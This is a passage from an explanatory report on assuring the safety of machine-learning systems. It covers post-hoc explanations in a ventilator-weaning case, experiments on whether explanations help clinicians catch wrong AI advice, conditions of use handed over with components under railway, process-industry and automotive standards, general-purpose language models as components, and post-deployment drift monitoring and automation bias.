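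DeepLIFT ranked sedation as the most important input on average, followed by the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. This ranking fits what the researchers learned from clinicians and from a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators. But it depends on the reference input, which the researchers set to the lowest value of each input in the data. No real patient is likely to have all those values at once, and a different reference could produce a different ranking. An average can also hide an input that matters a great deal for a few patients.

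Jia and colleagues examined robustness using the case of a 78-year-old woman. The network gave her a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. They generated three counterfactuals with scores of 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. The first and third changed five inputs, and the second changed nine. They conclude that at least five inputs must change to reverse the prediction, which they take as a sign of robustness for this patient. That probably claims too much, because the method searches for examples and does not rule out a reversal with fewer changes. All three counterfactuals lower the same pressure setting, change the ventilator's mode and add a successful trial of unaided breathing. In the first and third, the other two changes are small, such as a fall in blood oxygen saturation from 98 to 96 percent, so three changes might be enough.

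The breathing trial also deserves a closer look, because clinicians usually run one when they already think a patient may be ready. If the network depends heavily on the trial's result, its output may add little to what they already know, as with a sepsis alarm that depends on antibiotic orders.

The top claim in the safety case is that the model meets its safety requirement, and the explanations support three lower-level claims. The influential cases support the choice of training data, the counterfactuals support robustness, and the feature ranking supports a valid clinical association, which is the first part of the IMDRF's scheme for clinical evaluation. The researchers mark the robustness claim as unfinished because one patient is not enough, and they do not develop the claims about data quality and analytical validation. Nobody had used the model to treat patients. Jia and colleagues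 conclude that explanations are a valuable part of a safety case but cannot assure safety alone, and that a model like this will often need a clinical trial as well. The developer must also generate new explanations whenever the model changes.

### Do explanations help operators catch errors?

A safety case may rely on the operator to catch the model's mistakes, on the assumption that explanations make them easier to notice. To test that assumption, researchers have to show people some wrong outputs, with and without explanations, and compare how many they accept in each case.

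*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a large experiment with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI models' predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models.

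With the standard model and its explanations, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. With a biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not restore it, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a summary of the results. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could have seen from these details that the model was using the wrong information.

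Other studies separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), a model's predictions raised clinicians' average balanced accuracy (which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles) from 66.2 to 72.3 percent. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further, but it did increase trust and confidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with predictions and 88.5 percent with predictions and saliency maps. The last difference was not statistically significant.

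*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports an experiment that measured responses to correct and wrong advice separately. Explanations in ordinary language increased the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Participants overrode 40.0 percent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations therefore improved decisions overall, but there was no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

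For a safety case, how often operators catch wrong advice matters more than the overall improvement. If a developer assumes that operators will catch 90 percent of the model's errors and they catch only 40 percent, six times as many errors get through as the developer expected. The rate will vary between tasks, so the developer has to measure it with the intended operators.

The effect of an explanation also depends on its form and on who reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the model's suggestion and could then switch. When a wrong suggestion came with a text explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to it 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for people with experience. The experienced group switched to wrong suggestions more often, 59.0 percent of the time, when the explanation was a bar chart.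 A developer that tested text explanations only on its own engineers could therefore get a much too favourable result.

Medical expertise may also protect people from accepting a model's output uncritically. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diagnosis, in which explanations written by a language model made lay people more likely to do this. Experienced primary care doctors were more resistant to incorrect advice. The paper also concludes from other clinical research that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily making them better at recognising errors.

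Some results are more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a study of clinicians in which explanations improved a combined measure of accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, twenty doctors each assessed ten lung cancer patients, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. They correctly identified 72 percent of the positive cases alone and 87 percent with this help. But they received the predictions and explanations together, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

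Reviews of the field find no consistent benefit from explanations. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes the evidence on explanations and over-reliance as mixed, and tests warnings about possible errors as another remedy. Incorrect advice has a much clearer effect. It reduced clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies, according to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*.

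### Should high-stakes models be interpretable?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. As Jia and colleagues summarise her main argument, a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the complex model, the developer could use the explanation as the model instead. An operator who relies on a post-hoc explanation cannot tell whether it is wrong in the case at hand. With an interpretable model, a domain expert can see a dangerous rule directly, such as one that treats asthma as a sign of low risk from pneumonia.

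The ventilator study partly supports this position. Three of the four hard-to-interpret models did no better than logistic regression, so complexity alone did not improve performance. The scores also seem to depend on how a team builds each model. The ordinary neural network scored 0.784, but two deep networks scored 0.93 to 0.94 in a related example by McDermid and colleagues that used the same database. A team that put more work into an interpretable model might therefore narrow the gap.

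Even so, the gap between 0.827 and 0.923 is large. If it is real, a hospital that insists on logistic regression gets a model its staff can read, but more of its patients will have a badly timed removal. McDermid and colleagues think this trade-off should be settled case by case. Jia and colleagues agree with Rudin to the extent that a developer should choose the interpretable model when it performs about as well.

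A post-hoc explanation method that exposes one serious fault before release is useful, even if it would mislead someone about another case. McDermid and colleagues' two networks, for example, had almost the same accuracy on 231 test admissions (86.5 and 87.1 percent), so test results gave little reason to prefer either. DeepLIFT showed that the slightly more accurate network gave more importance to age and gender, while the other relied more on factors that clinicians would normally consider. Regulators can use this finding to decide what to ask about, and testers can use it to choose which groups to examine. It does not prove that the less accurate network is fairer, because other inputs can stand in for age or gender.

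*Explainable AI* (2026) compares this use of explanations to structural inspection, because explanations help to show why a model behaves as it does as well as how it performed on past tests. In engineering, reviewers can check an explanation against physical laws such as the conservation of energy, which is a firmer standard than an expert's judgment of plausibility. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes including explanations at five points in the process that DCB0129 and DCB0160 already require. During validation, for example, they would help to show whether individual predictions follow expected clinical reasoning.

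The weak point is the quality of the explanation methods. Jia and colleagues found no agreed way to measure it, and describe two evaluations with conflicting results on whether a simple gradient method was reliable. A developer could also try several methods and report only the one whose ranking looks most sensible. The safety case should therefore explain the developer's choice of method, as Jia and colleagues' does, and ideally also report what the other methods showed.

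The third position is that explanations of individual decisions give false comfort and that assurance should rely mainly on testing. The experiments are its best evidence, because they show that explanations can increase trust without helping people find errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, adds that most methods make a system seem more interpretable than it is. Testing the model and the operator together measures how often the pair fails, whatever the reason. EASA likewise puts performance first, requiring learning assurance before explainability because it considers explanations impractical without confidence in how the model performs.

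On this view, operators need information they can act on without judging the model's reasoning. EASA's guidance includes two examples: a measure of confidence in each output and a check that the inputs are within the operating domain. Some hospital staff seem to want something similar. In *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of their opinions, some said they wanted to understand the output and had no interest in how the model worked. Others feared that less experienced colleagues would follow the recommendation without question. But preferences vary. The heart specialists and other staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP best, but wanted to combine it with counterfactuals and simple rules. The paper also warns against reading a counterfactual as a treatment plan. Changing a ventilator's mode may change the network's prediction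 without making the patient any more ready to breathe alone.

Testing can also miss errors, since a model that has learned a misleading pattern can pass every test on data that contain the same pattern. The case against explanations, though strong for individual decisions, is therefore weak for development. A developer has good reason to build an interpretable model first and record how much a more complex one improves on it. If the improvement justifies the complex model, post-hoc explanations can suggest what to test next. An explanation shown to operators should count as a safeguard only after an experiment has found that operators catch more errors with it.

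### What each party can be asked to answer for

Explanations describe what a model does without justifying it. As McDermid and colleagues point out, an explanation method may show that a model gives great weight to one input, but the reasons for that weight lie in decisions people made during development. The developer chose the data, the type of model and the balance between misses and false alarms, so the developer has to justify the result. Explanations also make some excuses harder to accept. For example, a developer whose own analysis ranks antibiotic orders among the model's most important inputs cannot claim that a late sepsis alarm was unforeseeable.

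The user organisation can be held responsible for what it did with the explanations it received. A hospital that saw the ranking and bought the alarm anyway should be able to say why. If it lists explanations as a control in its own safety case, it should also be able to show that its staff use them properly. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes one way to check. In ten cases, without telling the doctors, the researchers shuffled the explanations for a model's recommended insulin doses so that each factor appeared with the wrong contribution. A hospital could do the same with invented patients. If staff are just as willing to accept a dose with a nonsensical explanation, the control isn't working.

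An operator can reasonably be held responsible for ignoring a clear warning if they had time to read it and the training to understand it. EASA places much of the responsibility for these conditions on the applicant, which must present explanations clearly and unambiguously and make them useful for judging whether a decision is appropriate. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) adds that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic.

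The law is less settled. McDermid and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether a doctor who failed to scrutinise a model's prediction would breach the duty of care. Explanations could make the doctor's position worse, because after a misdiagnosis, a reviewer could point out that the screen had highlighted bone density and ask why the doctor did not notice. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment suggests that many competent clinicians would not have noticed either. A developer that adds explanations without testing them on operators may therefore turn those operators into a liability sink without making patients safer.

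## Handing the system over with its conditions of use

Every safety case for a learned model contains assumptions about people outside the developer's organisation. For example, the freight-yard detector stays within its claimed failure rate only if the truck meets no more than about 9 percent of its obstacles at night, and the yard sets the shifts. At handover, such assumptions become duties of the user organisation. English hospitals receive these duties as the transferred risk controls in a manufacturer's safety case report. Process plants, railways and car makers have similar arrangements, which they developed for conventional equipment.

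### Safety manuals for bought components

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant. *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), a guide from an industry group called the 61508 Association, explains why the parties need a handover document. The maker of a level sensor knows how the sensor can fail, while the integrator knows the plant, the surroundings and how often staff can test and maintain the equipment. The standard therefore requires the maker to provide a *safety manual*.

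A component's manual lists its intended applications, each way it can fail and how often, the environmental limits on its use, the tests and maintenance it needs, and how to report a failure to the maker. Software does not wear out, so its manual instead covers the software's interfaces, the equipment it needs, the *safe state* it falls back to after certain failures, and the assumptions its developers made. The maker has to justify each claim in the manual.

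By building the component into a safety function, the integrator in effect accepts these conditions, so it must first check that the plant can meet them. The component's safety rating depends on compliance with the manual. If staff cannot test a sensor as often as the manual requires, the integrator can no longer claim the rating and has to choose another sensor or redesign the safety function.

A buyer who relies on a product's certificate still needs its safety manual. IEC 61508 does not require certificates, and a component without a safety manual does not comply with the standard even if it has a certificate. The 61508 Association also warns that a certificate may describe only the best case. For example, the same configurable controller can earn a rating with one set of modules and none with another.

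### Railway application conditions

Railway signalling has a stricter way of passing conditions on. The European standard EN 50129, in the edition issued by the Dutch standards body NEN (2018), requires each safety case to list *safety-related application conditions*. These are rules for configuring, installing, operating, maintaining and scrapping the equipment. A company that builds a signalling system from several products must show, for every condition in each product's safety case, either that its own design fulfils the condition or that it has added the condition to its own list.

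If a track sensor needs a stable power supply and a yearly cleaning, the signalling company can provide the power supply but has to pass the cleaning requirement on to the railway. The railway then accepts the whole system on the basis of the safety case and an independent assessor's report. The railway can rely on an earlier assessment of a standard product, but not on another railway's acceptance of a specific installation, and the same principle applies to local validation.

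If the railway cannot keep to a limit, the safety case no longer covers the system unless someone adds special measures. For example, if a line is colder than the equipment can tolerate, the supplier and the railway can agree to control the climate around it. Finding such conflicts early helps. Ireland's rail regulator, the CRR, requires every chapter of a project safety case to set out its constraints, dependencies and assumptions, and in some cases prefers applicants to work with the railway that will run the vehicles. One weakness of carrying conditions forward is that they accumulate with the railway, which has nobody to pass them to.

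BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026) is the British version of a new edition of EN 50129 that will fully replace the old one in May 2029. Its list of significant changes does not mention application conditions.

### Components for an unknown car, and agreements for a known one

Suppliers often start developing a car component before they know which car it will go into. The automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a component a *safety element out of context*. Renesas, a chip maker, gives operating systems as an example. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and develops the component to meet them. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what the supplier then hands over, including a safety manual and the assumptions it made about the component's electrical and physical surroundings and its use, such as that the vehicle has a safety mechanism elsewhere.

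Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a document from another chip maker, makes the integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling every assumption of use. According to Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software*, the integrator must also compare the component's specification with the vehicle's requirements and test the component on the real hardware. If an assumption is false, the integrator can show that the difference is harmless, change the vehicle, or ask for a different component.

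When a supplier develops a part for a particular car, it signs a *development interface agreement* with the carmaker. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) describes how Ford handled these agreements in pilot projects. The agreement specifies who writes each document, when the other company sees it, whether that company gets a copy or may only read it on the supplier's premises, and how thoroughly that company reviews it. The carmaker then sends a team to assess the supplier's work and recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

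Frese and colleagues suggest that the agreement also name the documents the supplier will not hand over. This would be particularly useful for a learned model, because a carmaker that will never see the training data should know that before planning its own tests.

For learned components, the two companies may have no settled error rate to put in their agreement. ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance on AI in road vehicles, assumes that somebody has already divided up the whole vehicle's tolerable risk to set targets for the AI component. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), nobody has done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a person to take over on request.

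### What the document must hold for a learned model

Most headings in a safety manual suit a learned model, but the failure rate has to come with the assumed profile and the results for each subgroup. The 61508 Association points out that nobody can class a failure as safe or dangerous without knowing the application. For example, a false alarm that stops a slow truck in an empty yard only causes a delay, but one that makes a car brake hard in traffic can cause a crash.

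The table shows what a developer could write for the freight-yard detector. All the entries are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Detect people, vehicles and objects over 30 cm high in the path of a yard truck |
| Excluded uses | Public roads, and any yard where children may be present |
| Operating domain | Paved routes, up to 15 km/h, no snow or fog |
| Performance by subgroup | Miss rates for people standing, crouching and wearing work clothes, by day and at night, with the number of trials for each |
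| Assumed profile | At most 9 percent of obstacles at night |
| Known failures | Often misses flat trailers seen from behind |
| What the operator must do | Watch no more than three trucks, and answer a request for help within ten seconds |
| When to stop | After any collision or camera fault, after two misses within 30 days, or after a change to the camera or software |

Readers can use the number of trials to judge how far to trust each rate. The 61508 Association considers it misleading to quote predicted failure rates to two or three decimal places, even for ordinary equipment, because such predictions are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

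Article 13 of the AI Act will require much of this in the instructions for a high-risk system, including the purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, oversight measures and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. It does not expressly require the assumed profile or a level of failure at which to stop. A buyer who wants them should put both in the contract.

Each entry also has to be precise enough to act on. "Use in suitable lighting" is a typical bad condition, because the yard can't tell whether it is complying. The table compares this condition with a better version, again with invented figures.

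| Part of the condition | "Use in suitable lighting" | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | "Suitable" | At least 20 lux at ground level along the whole route |
| Check | None | Light meters at the four darkest points report every minute |
| Response | None | The truck stops if a meter reads less than 20 lux or stops reporting |
| Owner | Nobody | The yard's maintenance manager, who compares the meters with a hand-held one every month |
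| Evidence | None | At every light level from 20 lux upwards, the detector missed fewer than 1 obstacle in 1,000 |

With this condition, the developer could drop the 9 percent limit, and the yard would pay for lamps instead of restricting its night shift. Glare needs a separate condition, because low sun can dazzle a camera even when every meter reads far more than 20 lux.

### How conditions of use fail

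Users can follow a condition of use only if they can check whether it is met. A hospital cannot follow an instruction to use a model only on "patients similar to the training population" unless the developer describes that population in terms the hospital records. Automatic checks can help, but they also make mistakes. The National Academies describe a car that is allowed to drive itself only on freeways, by day and in good weather. It could use satellite positioning to identify the road and a camera to look for fog. If a learned model interprets the camera image, it will sometimes miss the fog, and the car will drive outside its operating domain without warning. The developer therefore has to report how often the check fails as well as how often the main model does.

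A condition can also have too many possible owners. OPC Foundation's *Safety manual* lists what the manual for certain industrial devices must contain. For one timing value, it leaves the response to errors to the vendor, the integrator or both. That wording makes sense in a standard for many products, but if a vendor copied it into the manual for a single device, the vendor and the integrator could each assume that the other had handled the errors.

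*The developer warns against a use that it could have prevented by design.* In May 2016, a Tesla driver using the Autopilot driver-assistance system died near Williston, Florida, when the car hit a truck that was crossing the highway. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to limited-access roads, but the car let the driver use it on this road, which had crossing traffic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that letting drivers use the system against the manufacturer's guidance had contributed to this driver's overreliance on it. The board recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

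A general disclaimer does even less to control risk than a specific warning. SMIRK's disclaimer makes users responsible for all risks, which does no harm while the system runs only in a simulator, but in a real car it would not change the chance of a collision. A reviewer can test a condition of use by asking what happens in the system, or in the user organisation, when somebody breaks it. If nothing happens, the safety case should not count the condition as a control.

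*The document never reaches the operator.* Pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX did not know about its new subsystem, so they could not have followed any instructions about it. Something similar can happen inside a software company. In *Green Lighting ML*, Gupta and Galinkin (2020) observe that the engineers who deploy a model often do not know its details or weaknesses. They suspect that developers skip the documentation because it takes too much manual work and brings them little benefit, and they propose automated checks in the tools that engineers already use. Their short security paper offers no measurements of its own, but the explanation is plausible.

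In a hospital, the instructions for an alarm may reach the purchasing department but not the night-shift nurse who has to respond to it. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) calls for owners and users to clearly understand their responsibilities and to use a system only in settings where it has been validated. The hospital therefore has to turn each condition of use into something staff encounter at work, such as a message on the screen, a step in a procedure or a duty on the rota. The handover is incomplete if nurses don't know when to stop using the alarm, which the hospital can check by asking a few of them.

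### General-purpose models as components

Even the supplier of an out-of-context component has some idea of how it will be used, but the provider of a general-purpose language model may have almost none, because customers use the same model to write advertisements and to summarise patient records. Suppose a company builds such a model into a hospital's prescribing system to list each patient's drug allergies from old clinical notes. If the model leaves out a penicillin allergy, a doctor may prescribe penicillin to that patient.

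Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build a model into their own systems enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it suits, the acceptable use policy, the input and output formats, the technical requirements and information about the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. Annex XII does not require a failure rate for any particular task, so the company building the system has to measure, for example, how often the model misses an allergy.

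There is also no detailed standard for this documentation. By October 2026, the European Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It refers providers to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

Suppliers' terms often place duties on the customer. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including medicine, critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. Such a rule sets a condition of use but gives the integrator no estimate of how many errors the reviewer will have to catch.

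Railway engineers have a procedure for a similar problem. EN 50129 covers equipment that a supplier did not develop for signalling, such as a power supply or display screen. According to NEN, the integrator needs to know at least what the equipment does, its interfaces, its technical constraints, its failure rate and its conditions of use. For each dangerous failure, the integrator then has three options:

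1. Show that the failure cannot credibly occur.
2. Provide a complete safety demonstration for the equipment.
3. Counteract the failure from outside and bring the system to a safe state in time.

The first option is not available for the allergy list. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) cites a mathematical argument that every language model, whatever its design or size, produces false statements for some inputs. The argument doesn't show how often this happens, but it rules out claiming that it never does. The second option is hardly realistic for an integrator that has not seen the training data or the details of the design.

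That leaves the third option, which is to have the integrator require a pharmacist to read the original notes before the first dose of any drug that commonly causes allergic reactions, whatever the model's list contains. This check works even when the model fails, but it uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save. It also needs an exception for emergencies, because a patient with sepsis cannot wait long for antibiotics.

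Under EN 50129, the integrator must also count the equipment's entire failure rate against the safety target if it cannot tell which internal faults lead to the dangerous failure. It must have a plan for handling product changes as well, for example by switching off automatic updates, which the customer of an online model may not be able to do.

*LAAF* (Layered Accountability Architecture Framework) reviews 122 studies of accountability for language model applications, together with 12 regulatory documents and standards. It lists which party can produce which record, and the table adapts that list.

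| Party | Records it can produce |
|---|---|
| Provider of the general-purpose model | Model card (a summary of the model's purpose, test results and limits), evaluation reports, disclosures about systemic risk |
| Company that trains the model further | Records of the extra training and of later changes in behaviour |
| Integrator | Reasons for the design, application logs, sources the model used for each answer |
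| User organisation | Policies, allocation of roles, audit trails |
| Operator | Records of reviews and approvals |

In the allergy example, only the provider can show how it trained the original model. The integrator can log which notes the model read, and the hospital can show who was assigned to check the list. A model card cannot replace these later records. As Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, it describes the model at release, and the system in use may have changed since. They would also like each output to be recorded with the model version, the instructions the model received, its sources and its uncertainty, but they found no standard format for such a record.

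A hospital can instruct its own staff but has no authority over the model's provider. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that it can influence the provider only through its choice of model, the contract and whatever duties regulation imposes. They judge from the literature, without counting failures, that accountability most often breaks down at this boundary between hospital and provider. They rated only 28 of the 122 studies as high quality. Their framework also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it, so it suits the allergy list much better than the yard truck.

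An integrator has the most influence before it signs the contract. It can ask for a fixed model version for a stated period, notice before the provider withdraws or changes it, a list of known failures, and permission to share its own test results with the hospitals that buy the system. If the provider refuses, the integrator has to rely entirely on outside checks such as the pharmacist's, or keep the model out of any function that patient safety depends on.

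## Monitoring, supervising and updating the system in operation

An integrator's contract can fix the model version, but the patients, equipment and staff around the model will still change. *Drift* is a change in the inputs, or in what they mean, after the model was tested. A new X-ray machine changes the inputs. A new virus can change what they mean, because the same shadow on a lung then points to a different disease. While the system is in use, somebody has to monitor its performance, supervise its decisions and control changes to it. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), practical guidance on this phase in aviation is still vague or leaves developers and operators to work out the process themselves.

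### Checks on inputs, outputs and outcomes

A hospital that uses a model to read chest X-rays can monitor it at three points.

| Check | Example | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Are the images darker or more often rotated than before? | Seconds | Many changes do no harm |
| Outputs | Does the model report pneumonia more often than expected? | Days or weeks | A real outbreak looks like a fault |
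| Confirmed outcomes | How many confirmed cases did the model find? | Weeks to years | Few cases, and they arrive late |

The developer can supply the software for all three, but the images and the later diagnoses are in the hospital's records. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that confirmed outcomes are often late, costly or missing. The problem is smaller in some other fields. The National Academies note that a self-driving car can compare its prediction of a pedestrian's path with the true path within seconds.

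Inputs are the easiest to monitor. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies suggest that a hospital could record what its images look like when it accepts a model, then re-evaluate the model if the images change. But an input alarm doesn't show that the model has got worse. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and ran two models on the altered images. A monitor of the models' internal summaries of the images raised an alarm in 97 percent of the tests, compared with 52 percent for a monitor of the outputs.

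The researchers then changed the internal summaries in a way that could not affect any output. The first monitor raised an alarm in all six of these tests, and the output monitor in none. The internal summaries were still useful, because a signal from them best predicted how much the models' ranking of patients would worsen, while signals from the outputs best predicted how much the models' probabilities would worsen. The alterations were artificial and both models were mediocre on these images (AUROC 0.73 and 0.71), so the percentages may not carry over to a hospital. An input alarm is a good reason to inspect the scanner, but the hospital needs other evidence before it withdraws the model.

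Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried several kinds of check on two commercial X-ray products, using past images from two NHS trusts. To monitor outputs they used a *cumulative sum chart*, which adds up small pieces of evidence:

$$W_t=\max\left(0,\;W_{t-1}+\ln\frac{P(y_t\mid\text{odds doubled})}{P(y_t\mid\text{no change})}\right)$$

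Here *yₜ* is the model's latest output and *Wₜ* is the running total. Suppose the model normally reports a finding in 10 percent of patients of a certain age and sex. Each report of the finding then adds 0.60 to the total, and each image without one subtracts 0.095. The total keeps falling back to zero if nothing has changed, but if the odds of a report have doubled, it climbs by about 0.03 per image on average until it crosses a limit. Luis and colleagues used a matching chart to detect halved odds. One product triggered an alarm for doubled odds on one finding and alarms for halved odds on two others. The other product triggered a single alarm, for doubled odds. The researchers ran many charts without correcting for the number of charts, so some of these alarms may be due to chance.

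The researchers' input check flagged 78 of 898 images, and about 90 percent of these had a real quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient. The number flagged means little, because they calculated the threshold from the same images, using a method that would flag somewhat under a tenth of them in any case. At the second trust, the software deleted the data for both checks after 30 days, before anyone had extracted them. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

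Drift monitors look at many inputs together, while a detector of unfamiliar inputs, such as SMIRK's anomaly check, judges each input separately and can reject it before anyone relies on the output. These detectors can also miss unfamiliar inputs. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) labelled foreign marks and objects by colour in 11,355 images and made versions with the colours swapped. Among marks that were hard to detect, detectors usually did better on those that resembled the part of the image the model relies on. For example, a detector for a skin-cancer model might notice a brown stain beside a mole but miss a green one. The National Academies also want shared test data for detectors that check whether a system is inside its operating domain. Until such data exist, a buyer has little basis for comparing products.

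### How long it takes to notice a decline

Suppose that a sepsis alarm had a sensitivity of 80 percent when the hospital accepted it, and that this has fallen to 70 percent. The hospital wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5 percent of the time if nothing has changed, and that notices the fall 80 percent of the time. The number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}+0.842\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}}{0.8-0.7}\right)^2\approx 109$$

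The figure 1.645 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms and 0.842 from the 80 percent chance of noticing. A hospital with ten cases a month, slightly more than the average at each of the two small hospitals in the Mass General Brigham trial, would wait eleven months. By then the alarm would have missed about 33 patients instead of the expected 22.

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Confirmed cases needed | One hospital, 10 cases a month | Twenty such hospitals |
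|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 419 | 42 months | 9 weeks |
| 70% | 109 | 11 months | 17 days |
| 60% | 29 | 3 months | 4 days |
| 50% | about 13 | 6 weeks | 2 days |

These figures are for a single test at the end of the period. If the hospital repeats the test every month, its false alarm rate will exceed 5 percent unless it sets a stricter limit or uses a running total. It also has to keep its records until the test ends. The AI Act will require deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but a hospital that deletes them after six months cannot review the first half of an eleven-month test.

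The count must include cases that the alarm missed, which can be hard to find. At Hospital B in the earlier example, the alarm did not sound for 886 of 1,000 patients, four of whom had the condition. Reviewers who picked records at random from this group would read about 220 records for each missed patient they found. This sampling is still necessary where nobody else would notice the error. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the images that a model has cleared on its own.

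The radiology societies propose treating the radiologist's final report as the correct answer when checking the model's output. This saves work, but a radiologist who has seen the output may have copied its mistake, and the mistake then counts as a success. For at least a sample of images, the radiologist should write the report before seeing the output.

### Pooling data across customers

The last column of the table shows why the developer should collect results from all its customers. Pooled results from twenty hospitals could reveal a problem in 17 days that one hospital would take eleven months to notice, provided the cause affects them all, as a faulty software update would. If sensitivity falls to 70 percent at only one hospital, the average for all twenty falls to 79.5 percent, and detecting that would take about 40,000 cases, or more than 16 years. The developer therefore has to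 look at each hospital's results as well as the average, and each hospital still has to watch for local causes, such as a new laboratory system.

Privacy law makes it hard to move patient records between organisations. The platform that Luis and colleagues tested processes images inside each hospital and shares only totals. For the test above, a hospital needs to send only two numbers a month, the number of confirmed cases and how many of them the alarm caught. Finding the cause of a decline requires much more information, including the equipment used, the model version and often the images themselves.

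Luis and colleagues report that many hospitals lack the computer systems, specialist staff and steady funding that monitoring requires, and that it is often unclear who is responsible for it. Hospitals may also define a case differently from one another, which matters a great deal for sepsis. A developer has a commercial interest in good results, so customers should be able to see the pooled figures or have an independent body hold them. The purchase contract should specify which arrangement applies and set a shared case definition.

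### What a human supervisor can catch

Monitoring finds a pattern of errors after some of them have done harm. A supervisor is supposed to stop individual errors, which requires enough time, the right information, the authority to override the system and training in how it fails. EASA similarly lists training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery as parts of a workable human role.

Time is often the easiest of these to check. The freight-yard operator watches up to three trucks and must answer a request for help within ten seconds. A truck at 15 km/h travels about 42 metres in that time, too far for the operator to prevent a collision, so it has to stop before asking for help. In the Tempe crash, the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away, which was too late for any driver to take over safely, however well trained.

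Even with enough time, people can rely on a system too much, which is called *automation bias*. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. In a *commission error*, someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an *omission error*, someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. A nurse who assumes a patient is well because the sepsis alarm has not sounded makes an omission error, and an override button does not help because there is nothing to override.

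*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
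|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment covered a short period and used simulated suggestions presented as AI advice, so error rates in a clinic could be higher or lower.

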